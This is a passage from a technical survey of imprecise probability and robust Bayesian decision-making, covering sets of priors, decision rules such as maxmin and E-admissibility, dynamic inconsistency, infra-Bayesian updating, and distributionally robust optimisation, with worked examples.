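Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* offers a compromise. It allows every possible expected chance of heads but fixes how strongly each prior resists the data. Each prior counts as s imaginary flips, of which a fraction t landed heads, and t can be anything between 0 and 1. After h heads in n real flips, the expected chance of heads is

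(h + st) / (n + s)

so the bounds are h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s). Before any flips they are 0 and 1. With s = 2 and four heads in five flips, they are 4/7 and 6/7, or 0.57 and 0.86. The width is s/(n + s), which falls to about 0.02 after a hundred flips.

The model avoids inertia because it excludes priors that would take thousands of flips to move. It can also settle some questions while leaving others open. After the same five flips, the probability that the coin favours heads is between 0.66 and 0.98. Someone who needs a probability above 0.5 can go ahead, but someone who needs 0.95 must collect more data.

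The imprecise Dirichlet model's bounds do not depend on how many outcomes the analyst lists. Suppose four of the first five marbles from a bag are red. A flat prior gives the next marble a 71% chance of being red if the only categories are "red" and "not red", but 33% if she lists ten possible colours. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives 57% to 86% in both cases.

But the analyst still has to choose s, which determines how fast the model learns. With s = 1, the range after five flips would be 0.67 to 0.83. Choosing s is simpler than choosing a full prior distribution because it is a single number, but the data still don't determine its value.

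For measurements, Pericchi gives a similar set of *near-ignorance* priors. Each is a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially, and its centre can be anywhere. With four measurements averaging 2, each with variance 1, and priors of standard deviation 1, the posterior mean lies between about 1.65 and 2.35. If the priors were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and any centre, the posterior mean could be any number. A normal prior pulls the posterior mean harder the further away its centre is, whereas the pull of a double exponential prior has a limit. Since both sets allow the same centres, the shape of the tails is what allows learning.

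### Should belief itself be imprecise?

Philosophers disagree about whether rational belief is ever imprecise, but a statistician can use a set of priors as a practical check without settling that question. Mark Kaplan argued that an exact probability can fail to give "evidence its due", however good the person is at introspection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Miriam Schoenfield replies that evidence always supports a precise degree of belief, but that people with limited computing power need not find it. If she is right, every set of priors would be a sensitivity analysis that hasn't been finished.

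James Joyce argues for sets of priors by comparing two coins. You have seen one land heads about half the time in a hundred flips, and you know nothing about the other. A single prior can give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, although your evidence about them is very different. A set of priors can represent this difference by giving heads a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the second.

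A defender of precise probabilities can point out that the two beliefs respond differently to new data. If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss hardly changes for the familiar coin, but under a flat prior it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 for the other coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that this difference does not justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. That is true, but it helps Joyce only if the preference is rational, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

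The width of a range is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence. In White's puzzle, the probability starts at exactly 1/2 because the coin is symmetric, without any record of flips, and it widens into a range when evidence arrives. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other would leave a wide range even though they supplied plenty of evidence.

Levi's argument starts from the idea that one person can be divided between conflicting opinions, just as a committee can. Averaging the opinions would give a single prior, but the average can lose a judgment that everyone shares. Suppose two members both think that events X and Y are independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their average probability for both events happening is 5/18, but independence would require 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so the averaged prior treats the events as dependent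 even though neither member does. Levi's own theory is open to the same objection, because he required the set to include all such averages.

The argument that a set of priors represents ignorance better than a single prior is harder to settle. Jake Chandler argues that someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should also suspend it about the quantity's reciprocal. No single prior can be flat on both, just as none can be flat on both a coin's chance of heads and its odds of heads. The set of all priors treats the quantity and its reciprocal alike, but its range of estimates never narrows, however much data is collected.

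*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma for anyone who thinks belief should reflect only evidence. If the set includes every prior compatible with the evidence, new evidence can fail to change the range of probabilities, a problem called inertia. If the analyst removes some of those priors to make learning possible, she seems to be relying on something other than evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem extends beyond a few odd cases. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs does not suffer from inertia, and that such beliefs do better than precise ones at allowing learning while not depending on how someone describes the problem.

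The imprecise Dirichlet model supports Bradley on both points, since it allows learning from data and its inferences don't depend on how many colours the analyst lists. But five draws from a bag of marbles don't justify treating ignorance as worth two observations rather than one or ten. The dilemma has less force against an analyst who only wants a sensitivity check, because she never claimed that the evidence alone determined her set of priors and can say openly that part of it was her own judgement.

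## How can one decide when the priors in a set disagree?

An analyst who reports a range of answers may still have to act on them. Suppose a ticket costs 40 and pays 100 if a coin lands heads, and the priors in her set give heads probabilities ranging from 0.3 to 0.6. Her expected gain from buying the ticket then ranges from −10 to 20, while refusing it gains her nothing. Buying is better only under the priors that give heads a probability above 0.4, so the usual advice to maximise expected gain does not settle whether she should buy.

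### Three decision rules

One cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain over the set of priors is highest. Economists call this *maxmin expected utility*. Statisticians call it *Gamma-minimax*, because they usually work with losses and write Γ for the set of priors. Under this rule she refuses to buy the ticket, since her lowest expected gain from buying is −10. She would pay at most 30 for the ticket and would want at least 60 to issue one herself.

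Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any option that has the highest expected gain under at least one prior in the set. Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, forbids an option only if some other option has a higher expected gain under every prior. Both rules let her either buy or refuse. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules with several others, including an optimistic one that judges each option by its best case. Under that optimistic rule, she would pay up to 60.

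E-admissibility and maximality can permit different choices when there are three options. For example, she might also be offered a tails ticket, which costs 55 and pays 100 if the coin lands tails, and be allowed to buy one ticket or neither.

| Expected gain if the probability of heads is | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | −10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Tails ticket | 15 | 2.5 | −15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

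Under every prior, at least one of the tickets has an expected gain of 2.5 or more, so E-admissibility rules out refusing both tickets. Maximality permits refusing both because, for each ticket, there is a prior under which buying it is no better than refusing. The worst-case rule requires refusing both.

If she can toss a separate, fair coin to decide which ticket to buy, her expected gain is 2.5 under every prior, and all three rules forbid declining both tickets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that allowing such random choices does not always make the rules agree. If the set of priors leaves out some of its boundary points, comparing options two at a time can still fail to identify the ones that are best under some prior.

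### What the worst-case rule gives up

The best-known evidence for worst-case reasoning is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black and the other 80 are red or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and many would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow".

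No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more probable than red and the second implies the opposite. Both choices make sense for someone who allows any number of red balls from 0 to 80 and judges each bet by its worst case. In the worst case, black wins with probability 1/3 and red never wins, while "red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "black or yellow" with only 1/3.

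These choices violate the *independence axiom* of standard decision theory, which says that someone who prefers option f to option g must also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. If h is a bet on yellow, a toss between the black and yellow bets might win with a probability of only 1/6, while a toss between the red and yellow bets wins with probability 1/3 however many red balls there are. The preference for black over red reverses because the yellow bet is a *hedge* against the red bet, with a higher chance of winning when the red bet's chance is lower.

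Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper they published in final form in 1989, keep the axiom only for options h that are equally good whichever ball comes out. Such options cannot serve as hedges. Their other axioms are, roughly:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive.
- No option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
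- An option that is at least as good whichever ball comes out is at least as good overall.
- If two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- The person is not indifferent between all options.

They prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if maximising worst-case expected utility over a set of priors, and that the person's choices determine the set. But a set inferred from choices reflects both the person's evidence and her caution. Someone who buys the heads ticket only below 30 and issues it only above 60 may be that unsure about the coin, or she may have a wider range of opinions and be less cautious than the worst-case rule assumes.

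Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the Ellsberg choices are a mistake. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows something about it, so refusing bets with unclear odds is a sensible habit. People carry this habit into experiments where nobody can influence the draw. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether this explanation or Gilboa and Schmeidler's is correct.

### The prior behind a worst-case choice

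Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in the 1940s, treated estimation as a game. *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th Kind* (Hamze Bajgiran, Batlle and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for squared error. One player chooses the unknown θ to maximise the expected loss, and the other chooses a rule for estimating θ from the data to minimise it. If the first player can choose θ at random, their best strategy is a probability distribution over θ called the *least favourable prior*. The second player's best strategy is the Bayesian estimate under that prior.

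For a coin flipped 100 times with h heads, the estimate of the chance of heads with the smallest worst-case error is (h + 5)/110. This is the posterior mean under a prior that carries as much weight as ten extra flips, five of them heads. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.045 whatever the coin's bias. The observed share of heads, h/100, has a typical error of 0.05 for a fair coin, but its error is smaller than 0.045 if the true chance of heads is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

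Wald's *complete class theorem* extends the connection to rules that do not come from a worst-case analysis. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every θ and better for some. If θ has finitely many possible values, every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior. With infinitely many values, and under suitable conditions, every admissible rule either does this or is a limit of rules that do.

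A worst-case agent differs from a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior because her prior changes with the decision. If she plans 10,000 flips instead of 100, the least favourable prior is worth 100 imaginary flips instead of ten, although her plans are not evidence about the coin. She also refuses the heads ticket if it is the only one offered, and does the same with the tails ticket. A Bayesian would refuse the heads ticket only if she gave heads a probability of at most 0.4, and the tails ticket only if she gave heads a probability of at least 0.45, so no single prior supports both refusals. It remains in dispute whether people must use the same prior for all their decisions.

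### Elga's argument for a single prior

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that it does. Both tickets together cost 95 and pay 100 for certain. Suppose someone offers the analyst the heads ticket and then, a moment later, the tails ticket, and she knows in advance that both offers are coming. Refusing both would throw away a sure gain of 5. Yet if she applies E-admissibility or maximality to each offer separately, she may refuse both. (Elga's own bets have different stakes but the same sure gain.)

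Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could always bet at the midpoint of her range, 0.45, which would make the heads ticket worth exactly 45 to her. But someone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should be just as suspicious of an exact price. She could also narrow her range to fit each choice, so that refusing the heads ticket commits her to a probability of at most 0.4, but this would change her opinion of the coin without any new evidence about it.

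She could also refuse the heads ticket and plan to buy the tails ticket. Elga objects that the tails ticket has the same monetary consequences whether or not she has just refused another one, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. This objection is less persuasive because she can compare whole plans before the first offer and see that refusing both tickets is worse than buying both. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also argues that Elga did not establish his case.

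Elga originally claimed that his argument also applied to the worst-case rule, but in his 2012 *Errata* he withdrew that claim for an agent who looks ahead. If she buys the heads ticket, she will later add the tails ticket, because the heads ticket alone has a worst case of −10 and the two together guarantee a gain of 5. If she refuses the heads ticket, she will also refuse the tails ticket and end with nothing. She foresees this and buys both. Elga notes, however, that the same rule can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

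### When new information overturns a plan

This can happen with the urn. Suppose the analyst will win a prize if the ball is yellow, and can also name black or red as a second winning colour. She plans to name red, since "red or yellow" has the better worst case. She then learns that the ball is not yellow. After she updates every prior, the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of red between 0 and 2/3. Black now has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan. Decision theorists call this reversal *dynamic inconsistency*.

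Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that if she doesn't foresee the change, she may pay a small fee for the right to choose later and end up with "black or yellow", a bet she could have had without the fee. If she does foresee it, she will pay up to a third of the prize not to hear whether the ball is yellow. Dilation caused similar trouble with the bet in the previous section.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that rejecting free information is part of a trade-off that arises naturally when probabilities are unclear. A person who expects to choose differently later has a reason to limit her later options. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already considered comparing such a person to a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. They answer that the smoker cannot reason his cravings away, whereas the analyst can change her way of modelling uncertainty, which is her only obstacle.

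Dynamic inconsistency also matters for the brittleness theorems. In the earlier example with 1,000 measurements between 0 and 1, the priors shared a few moments and their posterior means ranged from 0 to 1. An analyst who updates every prior and then minimises her worst-case expected squared error reports 0.5, whatever the measurements are.

Had she chosen an estimation rule before seeing the data, she could have done far better. The coin formula works here too, with the sum of the measurements in place of the number of heads, because no distribution between 0 and 1 varies more than a coin with the same mean. For n measurements, the estimate is

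(sum + √n/2) / (n + √n)

With 1,000 measurements, this is very close to their average, and its typical error is at most 0.015 under every prior in the set. Brittleness is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who updates each prior before choosing than for someone who commits to a rule in advance.

### Ways to keep to the plan

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the set of priors should be *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for what the analyst might learn with another member's probabilities for everything else, given what she learns. Updating each prior in such a set never overturns a plan she chose by comparing worst cases.

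The urn set fails this test. If there are no red balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. If there are no yellow balls, the probability of black given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives black a probability of 1/9, but the analyst knows it is 1/3.

She could add all the missing combinations. The probability of black would then range from 1/9 to 1, and she would prefer "black or yellow" both before and after the news. She would then be consistent, but only by ignoring the one thing she knew about the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the original set is already rectangular if all she will learn is whether the ball is black, but they object that a theory of rational choice should also cover the other things she might learn.

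Another answer is to make the best plan in advance and carry it out, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff devised updating rules that produce this behaviour. In the urn example, Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the analyst can do this by dropping every prior with fewer than 20 red balls after she learns that the ball is not yellow. Red and black then both have a worst-case probability of 1/3, so she can still name red. They object that she learned nothing that counts against the priors she dropped. An analyst with no prize for yellow would learn the same fact but keep all her priors and name black.

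In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, which keeps all the priors but updates them differently. They designed it for agents whose hypotheses do not include the truth because the world is too complicated to describe in full. A hypothesis can specify some features, such as every second digit of a sequence being 0, and leave the rest open. The agent plans for the worst case among the possibilities left open. If the world has the specified features, the agent's expected payoff is at least the worst case it calculated.

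When the agent learns something, it updates each prior in two steps:

1. Remove the outcomes that did not happen, without rescaling the probabilities of the others.
2. Add the expected payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the removed outcomes, according to that prior.

It then rescales the whole set, which does not affect the choice, and compares options by their lowest total. Suppose the urn prize is worth 1 and the ball is not yellow. Naming red scores the probability of red plus the probability of yellow, which is 2/3 under every prior. Naming black scores the probability of black, which is 1/3, plus the probability of yellow. That total can be as low as 1/3, so she keeps to red. If yellow carried no prize, the worst cases would be 0 for red and 1/3 for black, and she would name black, as she would have planned.

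Brittleness depends on dividing by the probability each prior gave the data, however small, which the infra-Bayesian update does not do. If a prior made the data almost impossible, nearly all of its score comes from outcomes the data ruled out, which the current choice cannot affect. The analyst with 1,000 measurements would keep the estimation rule she had planned instead of switching to 0.5.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint still applies, because the analyst's choice depends on a prize for yellow that she knows she will not get. But statisticians do something similar whenever they judge an estimator by its average error over repeated samples, most of which never occur. Those who accept that practice have less reason to object to the analyst's choice.

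### A set that narrows as data accumulate

A worst-case agent also needs a set that responds to evidence. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) derive one from a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over the possible data distributions. For a coin, this is the usual prior or posterior for the chance of heads. They "distort" it by considering every way to reweight the data distributions without increasing any group's probability by more than a chosen factor. Each reweighting gives a probability of heads on the next flip, and these probabilities form the set.

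If the factor is 2, the lowest prediction is the average of the lower half of the posterior and the highest is the average of the upper half. Starting from a flat prior, an analyst who sees equal numbers of heads and tails gets these ranges:

| Flips seen | Probability of heads | Most she would pay for the heads ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 39 |
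| 100 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 46 |

At a price of 40, she refuses the ticket at first but buys it after 14 flips. Van Oosten and Wang prove that every distribution in the set approaches the true one in total variation if the posterior concentrates on the truth and the data distributions vary continuously with θ. So the set cannot stay unresponsive to data, as the set of all priors does. In this model, the posterior represents evidence and the factor represents caution, whereas a set inferred from choices combines the two.

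The analyst still has to start from a single second-order prior, though, and if her model is wrong, the set converges to the same wrong answer as the ordinary posterior. Van Oosten and Wang address this separately by also taking the worst case over all distributions within a chosen KL divergence of each model. For the earlier analyst who mistook a 70% coin for an 80% one, a divergence of about 0.028 would be enough to include the truth. Van Oosten and Wang leave decisions with several rounds of learning to future work, so their model does not yet resolve the problem of overturned plans.

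## How does distributionally robust optimisation protect a Bayesian decision?

Van Oosten and Wang guard against a wrong model by taking the worst case over all distributions within a chosen KL divergence of it. Operations researchers have turned this idea into a general method, *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The analyst starts from a *reference distribution*, her best estimate of how likely each outcome is. All distributions within a distance ε of it form her *ambiguity set*, a ball around the reference. She finds each decision's highest expected loss over this set and picks the decision for which it is lowest.

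Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of failing next year and a repair costs 100. A service contract costs 14 and covers any repair. Without the contract, the expected cost is 10, so an analyst who trusts the 10% estimate declines it. A KL ball of radius 0.02 around that estimate contains every failure probability from about 4.6% to 16.5%. The worst expected cost without the contract is 16.5, so an analyst who minimises the worst expected cost over the ball buys the contract.

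### Finding the worst case

It helps to imagine an opponent who sees the decision and then picks the most damaging distribution in the ball. Write P for the reference distribution, Q for the opponent's choice, f for the cost and KL(Q, P) for the divergence from Q to P. Take any positive number λ, multiply the probability of each outcome under P by exp(f/λ), and rescale so that the total is one. The result, P*, gives more probability to costly outcomes. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. Writing out the logarithms shows that

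E_Q[f] − λ KL(Q, P) = λ log E_P[exp(f/λ)] − λ KL(Q, P*)

The last term on the right can only lower the total, and KL(Q, P) is at most ε inside the ball. So for every λ,

E_Q[f] ≤ λε + λ log E_P[exp(f/λ)]

The opponent reaches this bound by choosing the tilted distribution that lies exactly ε from P, so the worst expected cost is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all positive λ. This *dual* form of the problem replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number. For the machine, the best λ is about 174. Tilting multiplies the odds of failure by exp(100/174), or 1.78, which raises the probability of failure from 10% to 16.5%.

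The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, but the multiplier depends on the loss from each outcome. The worst-case distribution therefore changes with the decision and does not describe the analyst's beliefs.

For a small ball there is a simpler formula. If the cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ under P, the right-hand side is roughly λε + μ + σ²/(2λ). It is smallest at λ = σ/√(2ε), as Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show, which gives

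worst expected cost ≈ μ + σ√(2ε)

The repair bill has a standard deviation of 30, so the approximation is 10 + 30 × 0.2, or 16, against the exact 16.5.

### Charging the opponent for distance

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent often use a different version, in which the opponent may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence. A high λ expresses trust in the reference distribution. The same identity solves this problem by showing that the opponent's best choice is P*. QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls the earlier version constraint preferences and this one multiplier preferences. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates games of this type to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of worst-case choice.

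For any one decision, each penalty corresponds to some radius, but which radius depends on the stakes. If a repair costs 200 instead of 100, an opponent confined to a ball of radius 0.02 still raises the failure probability to 16.5%. An opponent facing a penalty of 174 has more to gain and raises it to 26%, at a distance of about 0.10. An analyst who fixes the penalty therefore distrusts her model more when more money is at stake.

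### Where should the ball go?

A Bayesian decision involves several distributions, and the analyst could put a ball around any of them. In the normal example, four measurements average 2 and the posterior for θ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. Suppose the loss from a decision equals the next measurement, which varies around θ with variance 1. Averaging over the posterior gives the *predictive distribution* for that measurement, with mean 1.6 and variance 1.2.

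| KL ball of radius 0.02 around | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|
| the prior, with every prior in the ball updated | about 1.78 |
| the posterior | 1.69 |
| the likelihood at each θ | 1.80 |
| the predictive distribution | 1.82 |

The first two rows differ because updating magnifies changes to the prior. The difference is much larger when the prior and the data conflict. If the four measurements average 4, the posterior mean is 3.2, and no distribution within 0.02 of the posterior has a mean above 3.29. But moving 0.19% of the prior's probability to a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.5 gives a new prior that is still within 0.02 of the original, and its posterior mean is about 3.8.

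Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, keep doubts about the prior separate from doubts about the likelihood, since an analyst may have good reason to trust one more than the other. KL divergence suits this separation because the divergence between two joint distributions of a parameter and a future observation equals the divergence between their marginal distributions for the parameter, plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions for the observation given the parameter. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, decompose this joint divergence and pose two robustness problems with separate penalties.

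Hansen and Sargent also explain why a Bayesian with a single prior can plan before seeing the data or choose afterwards and reach the same action. Her expected loss is a sum over possible datasets, and she can minimise each term separately. With a ball around the prior, she can't, because the opponent's choice of prior affects all the terms at once, so her plan and her later choice can differ. Most Bayesian versions of DRO draw the ball after the data arrive, which avoids this conflict for a single decision.

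### A ball around each likelihood

Shapiro and colleagues' method, *Bayesian DRO*, draws a separate ball around the data distribution at each θ, finds the worst expected cost in each ball, and averages those costs over the posterior. The opponent can distort the distribution of outcomes given θ, but not the posterior probabilities of θ. They also describe a version with the ball around the posterior, but focus on doubts about the model.

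As data accumulate, the robust decisions provably converge to the best robust decision for the parameter value where the posterior concentrates, which is the one closest to the truth in KL divergence. The proof requires, among other conditions, a bounded range for θ and a prior density bounded above and away from zero. These conditions are stricter than those of some earlier results but easier to check. The limiting decision may still not be optimal for the true distribution, because the ball stays the same size and its centre may be wrong.

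Their main test is the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. Each unit ordered costs 3, each unsold unit costs 3 more, and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. In one experiment, true demand followed a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, cut off at zero, while the model assumed an exponential distribution. Each result is an average over 200 repetitions, each with five observations of demand.

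| Method | Average order | Mean cost | Variance of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian decision | 15.5 | 35.8 | 1,119 |
| Bayesian DRO, small balls | 18.2 | 36.2 | 824 |
| Bayesian DRO, large balls | 26.1 | 43.1 | 802 |
| Best order if demand distribution known | 17.4 | 31.0 | 641 |

The small balls, with an average radius of 0.07, cut the variance by 26% and raised the mean cost by only 1%. The large balls, with an average radius of 0.58, raised the mean cost by 20% and barely reduced the variance further. When the exponential model was correct, small balls lowered the variance by 30% with a similarly small increase in cost.

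Bayesian DRO did better than a method that ignores the model and draws a Wasserstein ball around the observed data when the model was right, but worse when it was wrong. In almost all the experiments, it also did better than methods that use KL balls around the observed data. KL balls can only reweight levels of demand that have already occurred, which is a severe restriction when there are only five.

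### Bayesian ambiguity sets

Averaging many worst cases leaves no single distribution that the decision is protected against. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, instead use one set of distributions for the whole problem, which they call a *Bayesian ambiguity set*. It can be either a KL ball around the predictive distribution or the set of all distributions whose KL divergence to the model, averaged over the posterior, is at most ε.

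The version centred on the predictive distribution fails in a common case. When measurements are normally distributed with unknown mean and variance, the standard prior gives a heavy-tailed predictive distribution (Student's t). Moving a small probability out to a distance M then adds a divergence that grows only with the logarithm of M, while the expected loss can grow in proportion to M. With a linear loss, the worst-case expected loss is therefore infinite however small the ball. Dellaporta and colleagues avoid this by replacing the predictive distribution with a finite random sample from it, which gives a finite answer to a slightly different problem.

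The averaged version avoids the difficulty for a large family of standard models, the *exponential family*, when the prior has a matching form. They prove that the set is then an ordinary KL ball around one member of the model, with a radius smaller than ε. The reduction in the radius reflects how uncertain the posterior still is. In the normal example the reduction is 0.1, so setting ε to 0.02 leaves the set empty, and setting it to 0.12 gives a worst cost of 1.80. If the analyst keeps ε at 0.12 while data accumulate, the margin above the mean grows from 0.20 towards 0.49. She has to lower ε as she learns more about θ, or the method becomes more cautious.

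In newsvendor tests with 20 observations and 500 repetitions, both versions gave a better combination of mean and variance than Bayesian DRO when demand followed a five-dimensional normal distribution that the model described correctly. In two simpler settings, the advantage appeared mainly with only 25 or 100 random draws to approximate the averages, and it disappeared with 900. In a test on 28 Dow Jones stocks, with 52 weeks of returns to fit the model and the next 12 to judge it, the averaged version performed about as well as Bayesian DRO and the predictive version did worse. The averaged version's main advantage there was speed, because the normal model turns the worst case into an explicit formula. It took about a hundredth of a second per problem, while Bayesian DRO took more than three seconds.

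### Posterior and likelihood sensitivity

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put one ball around the posterior and another around the likelihood at each θ. For small balls, they prove that

worst expected cost ≈ expected cost + a × (posterior sensitivity) + b × (likelihood sensitivity)

where a and b depend on the sizes of the two balls. With KL balls, we can measure both sensitivities as standard deviations, and a radius of 0.02 then gives a multiplier of 0.2. To find the posterior sensitivity, calculate the expected cost at each θ and take the standard deviation of these numbers over the posterior. To find the likelihood sensitivity, calculate the standard deviation of the cost at each θ and average it over the posterior. In the normal example, the two are 0.45 and 1.

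Suppose an analyst sets both multipliers to 0.2 and compares two decisions.

| | Expected cost | Posterior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Worst expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 11.0 |
| Decision B | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10.9 |

A has the lower expected cost, but B has the lower worst-case cost, mostly because it depends less on the exact value of θ. This reversal is fragile, because A becomes the better choice again if more data shrink both posterior sensitivities by just over 20% and leave everything else unchanged. Posterior standard deviations usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so this would take a little over 56% more data.

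With unlimited data, the posterior settles on one value of θ, the posterior sensitivity falls to zero, and the worst-case costs become 10.2 and 10.6. The likelihood sensitivity remains because outcomes still vary when θ is known, and estimating θ more precisely doesn't establish that the model describes this variation correctly. An analyst with a million observations could test the shape of her model and then choose a smaller ball around the likelihood, but the formula doesn't make this adjustment automatically.

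Gotoh and colleagues apply the expansion to pricing. Demand at price p is normal with mean a + bp and a known standard deviation of 3. The posterior for a has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.75, and the posterior for b has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 2.5. Without robustness, the best price is the one that maximises expected revenue, which is 5 and gives 12.50. Cutting the price to 4 lowers expected revenue by only 0.50, because revenue changes slowly near its maximum. But the standard deviation of revenue due to the posterior falls from about 63 to 40, and the standard deviation due to the likelihood falls from 15 to 12.

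With multipliers of 0.2, the expansion gives a robust price of about 2.20. If a and b were known exactly, the robust price would be 4.40, still below 5 because demand remains random. The example exaggerates the role of the posterior, since these settings give a 42% chance that raising the price increases demand. But it shows why adding a small amount of robustness can sacrifice little expected performance when the parameters are very uncertain. Gotoh and colleagues find the same when they double the posterior variance.

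The penalty version uses variances instead of standard deviations. If the two penalties are equal, the variances add up to the variance of the cost under the predictive distribution. For small distortions, treating the posterior and the likelihood separately therefore matters only if the analyst trusts one more than the other. An analyst worried about catastrophes can choose a different distance for the likelihood, so that the sensitivity to the likelihood measures how far the average cost in the worst few percent of outcomes exceeds the overall average.

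### What does this do for brittleness?

In the brittleness theorems, if measurements are fine enough, the range of posterior values stays as wide as possible however small the allowed change. In DRO, by contrast, the worst-case cost approaches the ordinary expected cost as the radius shrinks, as long as the cost doesn't have extremely heavy tails. A narrow notch in the distribution of a future outcome removes a tiny probability and barely affects an average. It becomes dangerous only when an observation lands in it and Bayes' rule divides by the evidence. If the ball is drawn after conditioning, that division has already been done, so a notch within the ball can't affect it.

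For the same reason, such a ball can't correct a posterior that is already wrong. The notched model in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.999 that θ is at least 0.999, whereas the original model gave about one chance in a million. In a KL ball of radius 0.02 around the notched posterior, the probability that θ is below 0.999 can rise only from 0.08% to about 1.2%. Raising it to one half would take a radius of nearly 3, far larger than any in the newsvendor table. With radii like those in the table, the analyst would be choosing a cautious action that is still based on the wrong posterior.

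Drawing the KL ball before conditioning isn't enough either, although it excludes some of the changes that a total variation ball allows. One earlier example replaced 1% of the probability in certain data distributions with narrow lumps at the four recorded values. This changes the distributions by 0.01 in total variation but by at least 0.07 in KL divergence, because the intervals containing the lumps become thousands of times more probable. With exact point masses, the divergence would be infinite.

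However, a KL ball can still contain notched distributions. DRO measures the divergence from the new distribution to the reference, which stays small if the new one only deletes something improbable. For the notched data distributions, the divergence from the originals is less than a millionth. It is also less than a millionth from the prior of the man who was certain that all million coins were fair to his colleague's prior. KL divergence gave protection in the discussion of stability because it was measured in the opposite direction, in which the divergence between these two priors is infinite.

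### Moving the centre of the ball

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, show the same weakness without notches. They fit a normal curve to data in which 20% of the values are outliers, and these pull the posterior away from most of the data. The true distribution then has an average KL divergence of 0.42 to the model, while a distribution whose mean is much too high has one of only 0.17. Any ball of this kind large enough to contain the true distribution also contains the bad one, so a decision that guards against the first must also guard against the second, which is worse and did not generate the data.

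Their remedy changes both the posterior and the distance. It uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), an integral probability metric based on smooth test functions. The analyst puts a Dirichlet prior directly on the data distribution, and the method then repeats two steps:

1. Draw a plausible data distribution, which in the simplest case means giving the observed values random weights.
2. Find the θ whose data distribution is closest to it in MMD.

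The average of the fitted distributions becomes the centre of an MMD ball. In the example with outliers, the true distribution is now 0.55 from the centre and the bad distribution is 0.65 from it, so a ball with a radius between these distances contains the true distribution but not the bad one.

This should also protect against notches, because the fit never uses the likelihood at a recorded value, and a notch a millionth wide changes the MMD by a negligible amount. But the analyst can no longer use her prior for θ directly. She can express prior opinions only through the Dirichlet prior on the whole data distribution.

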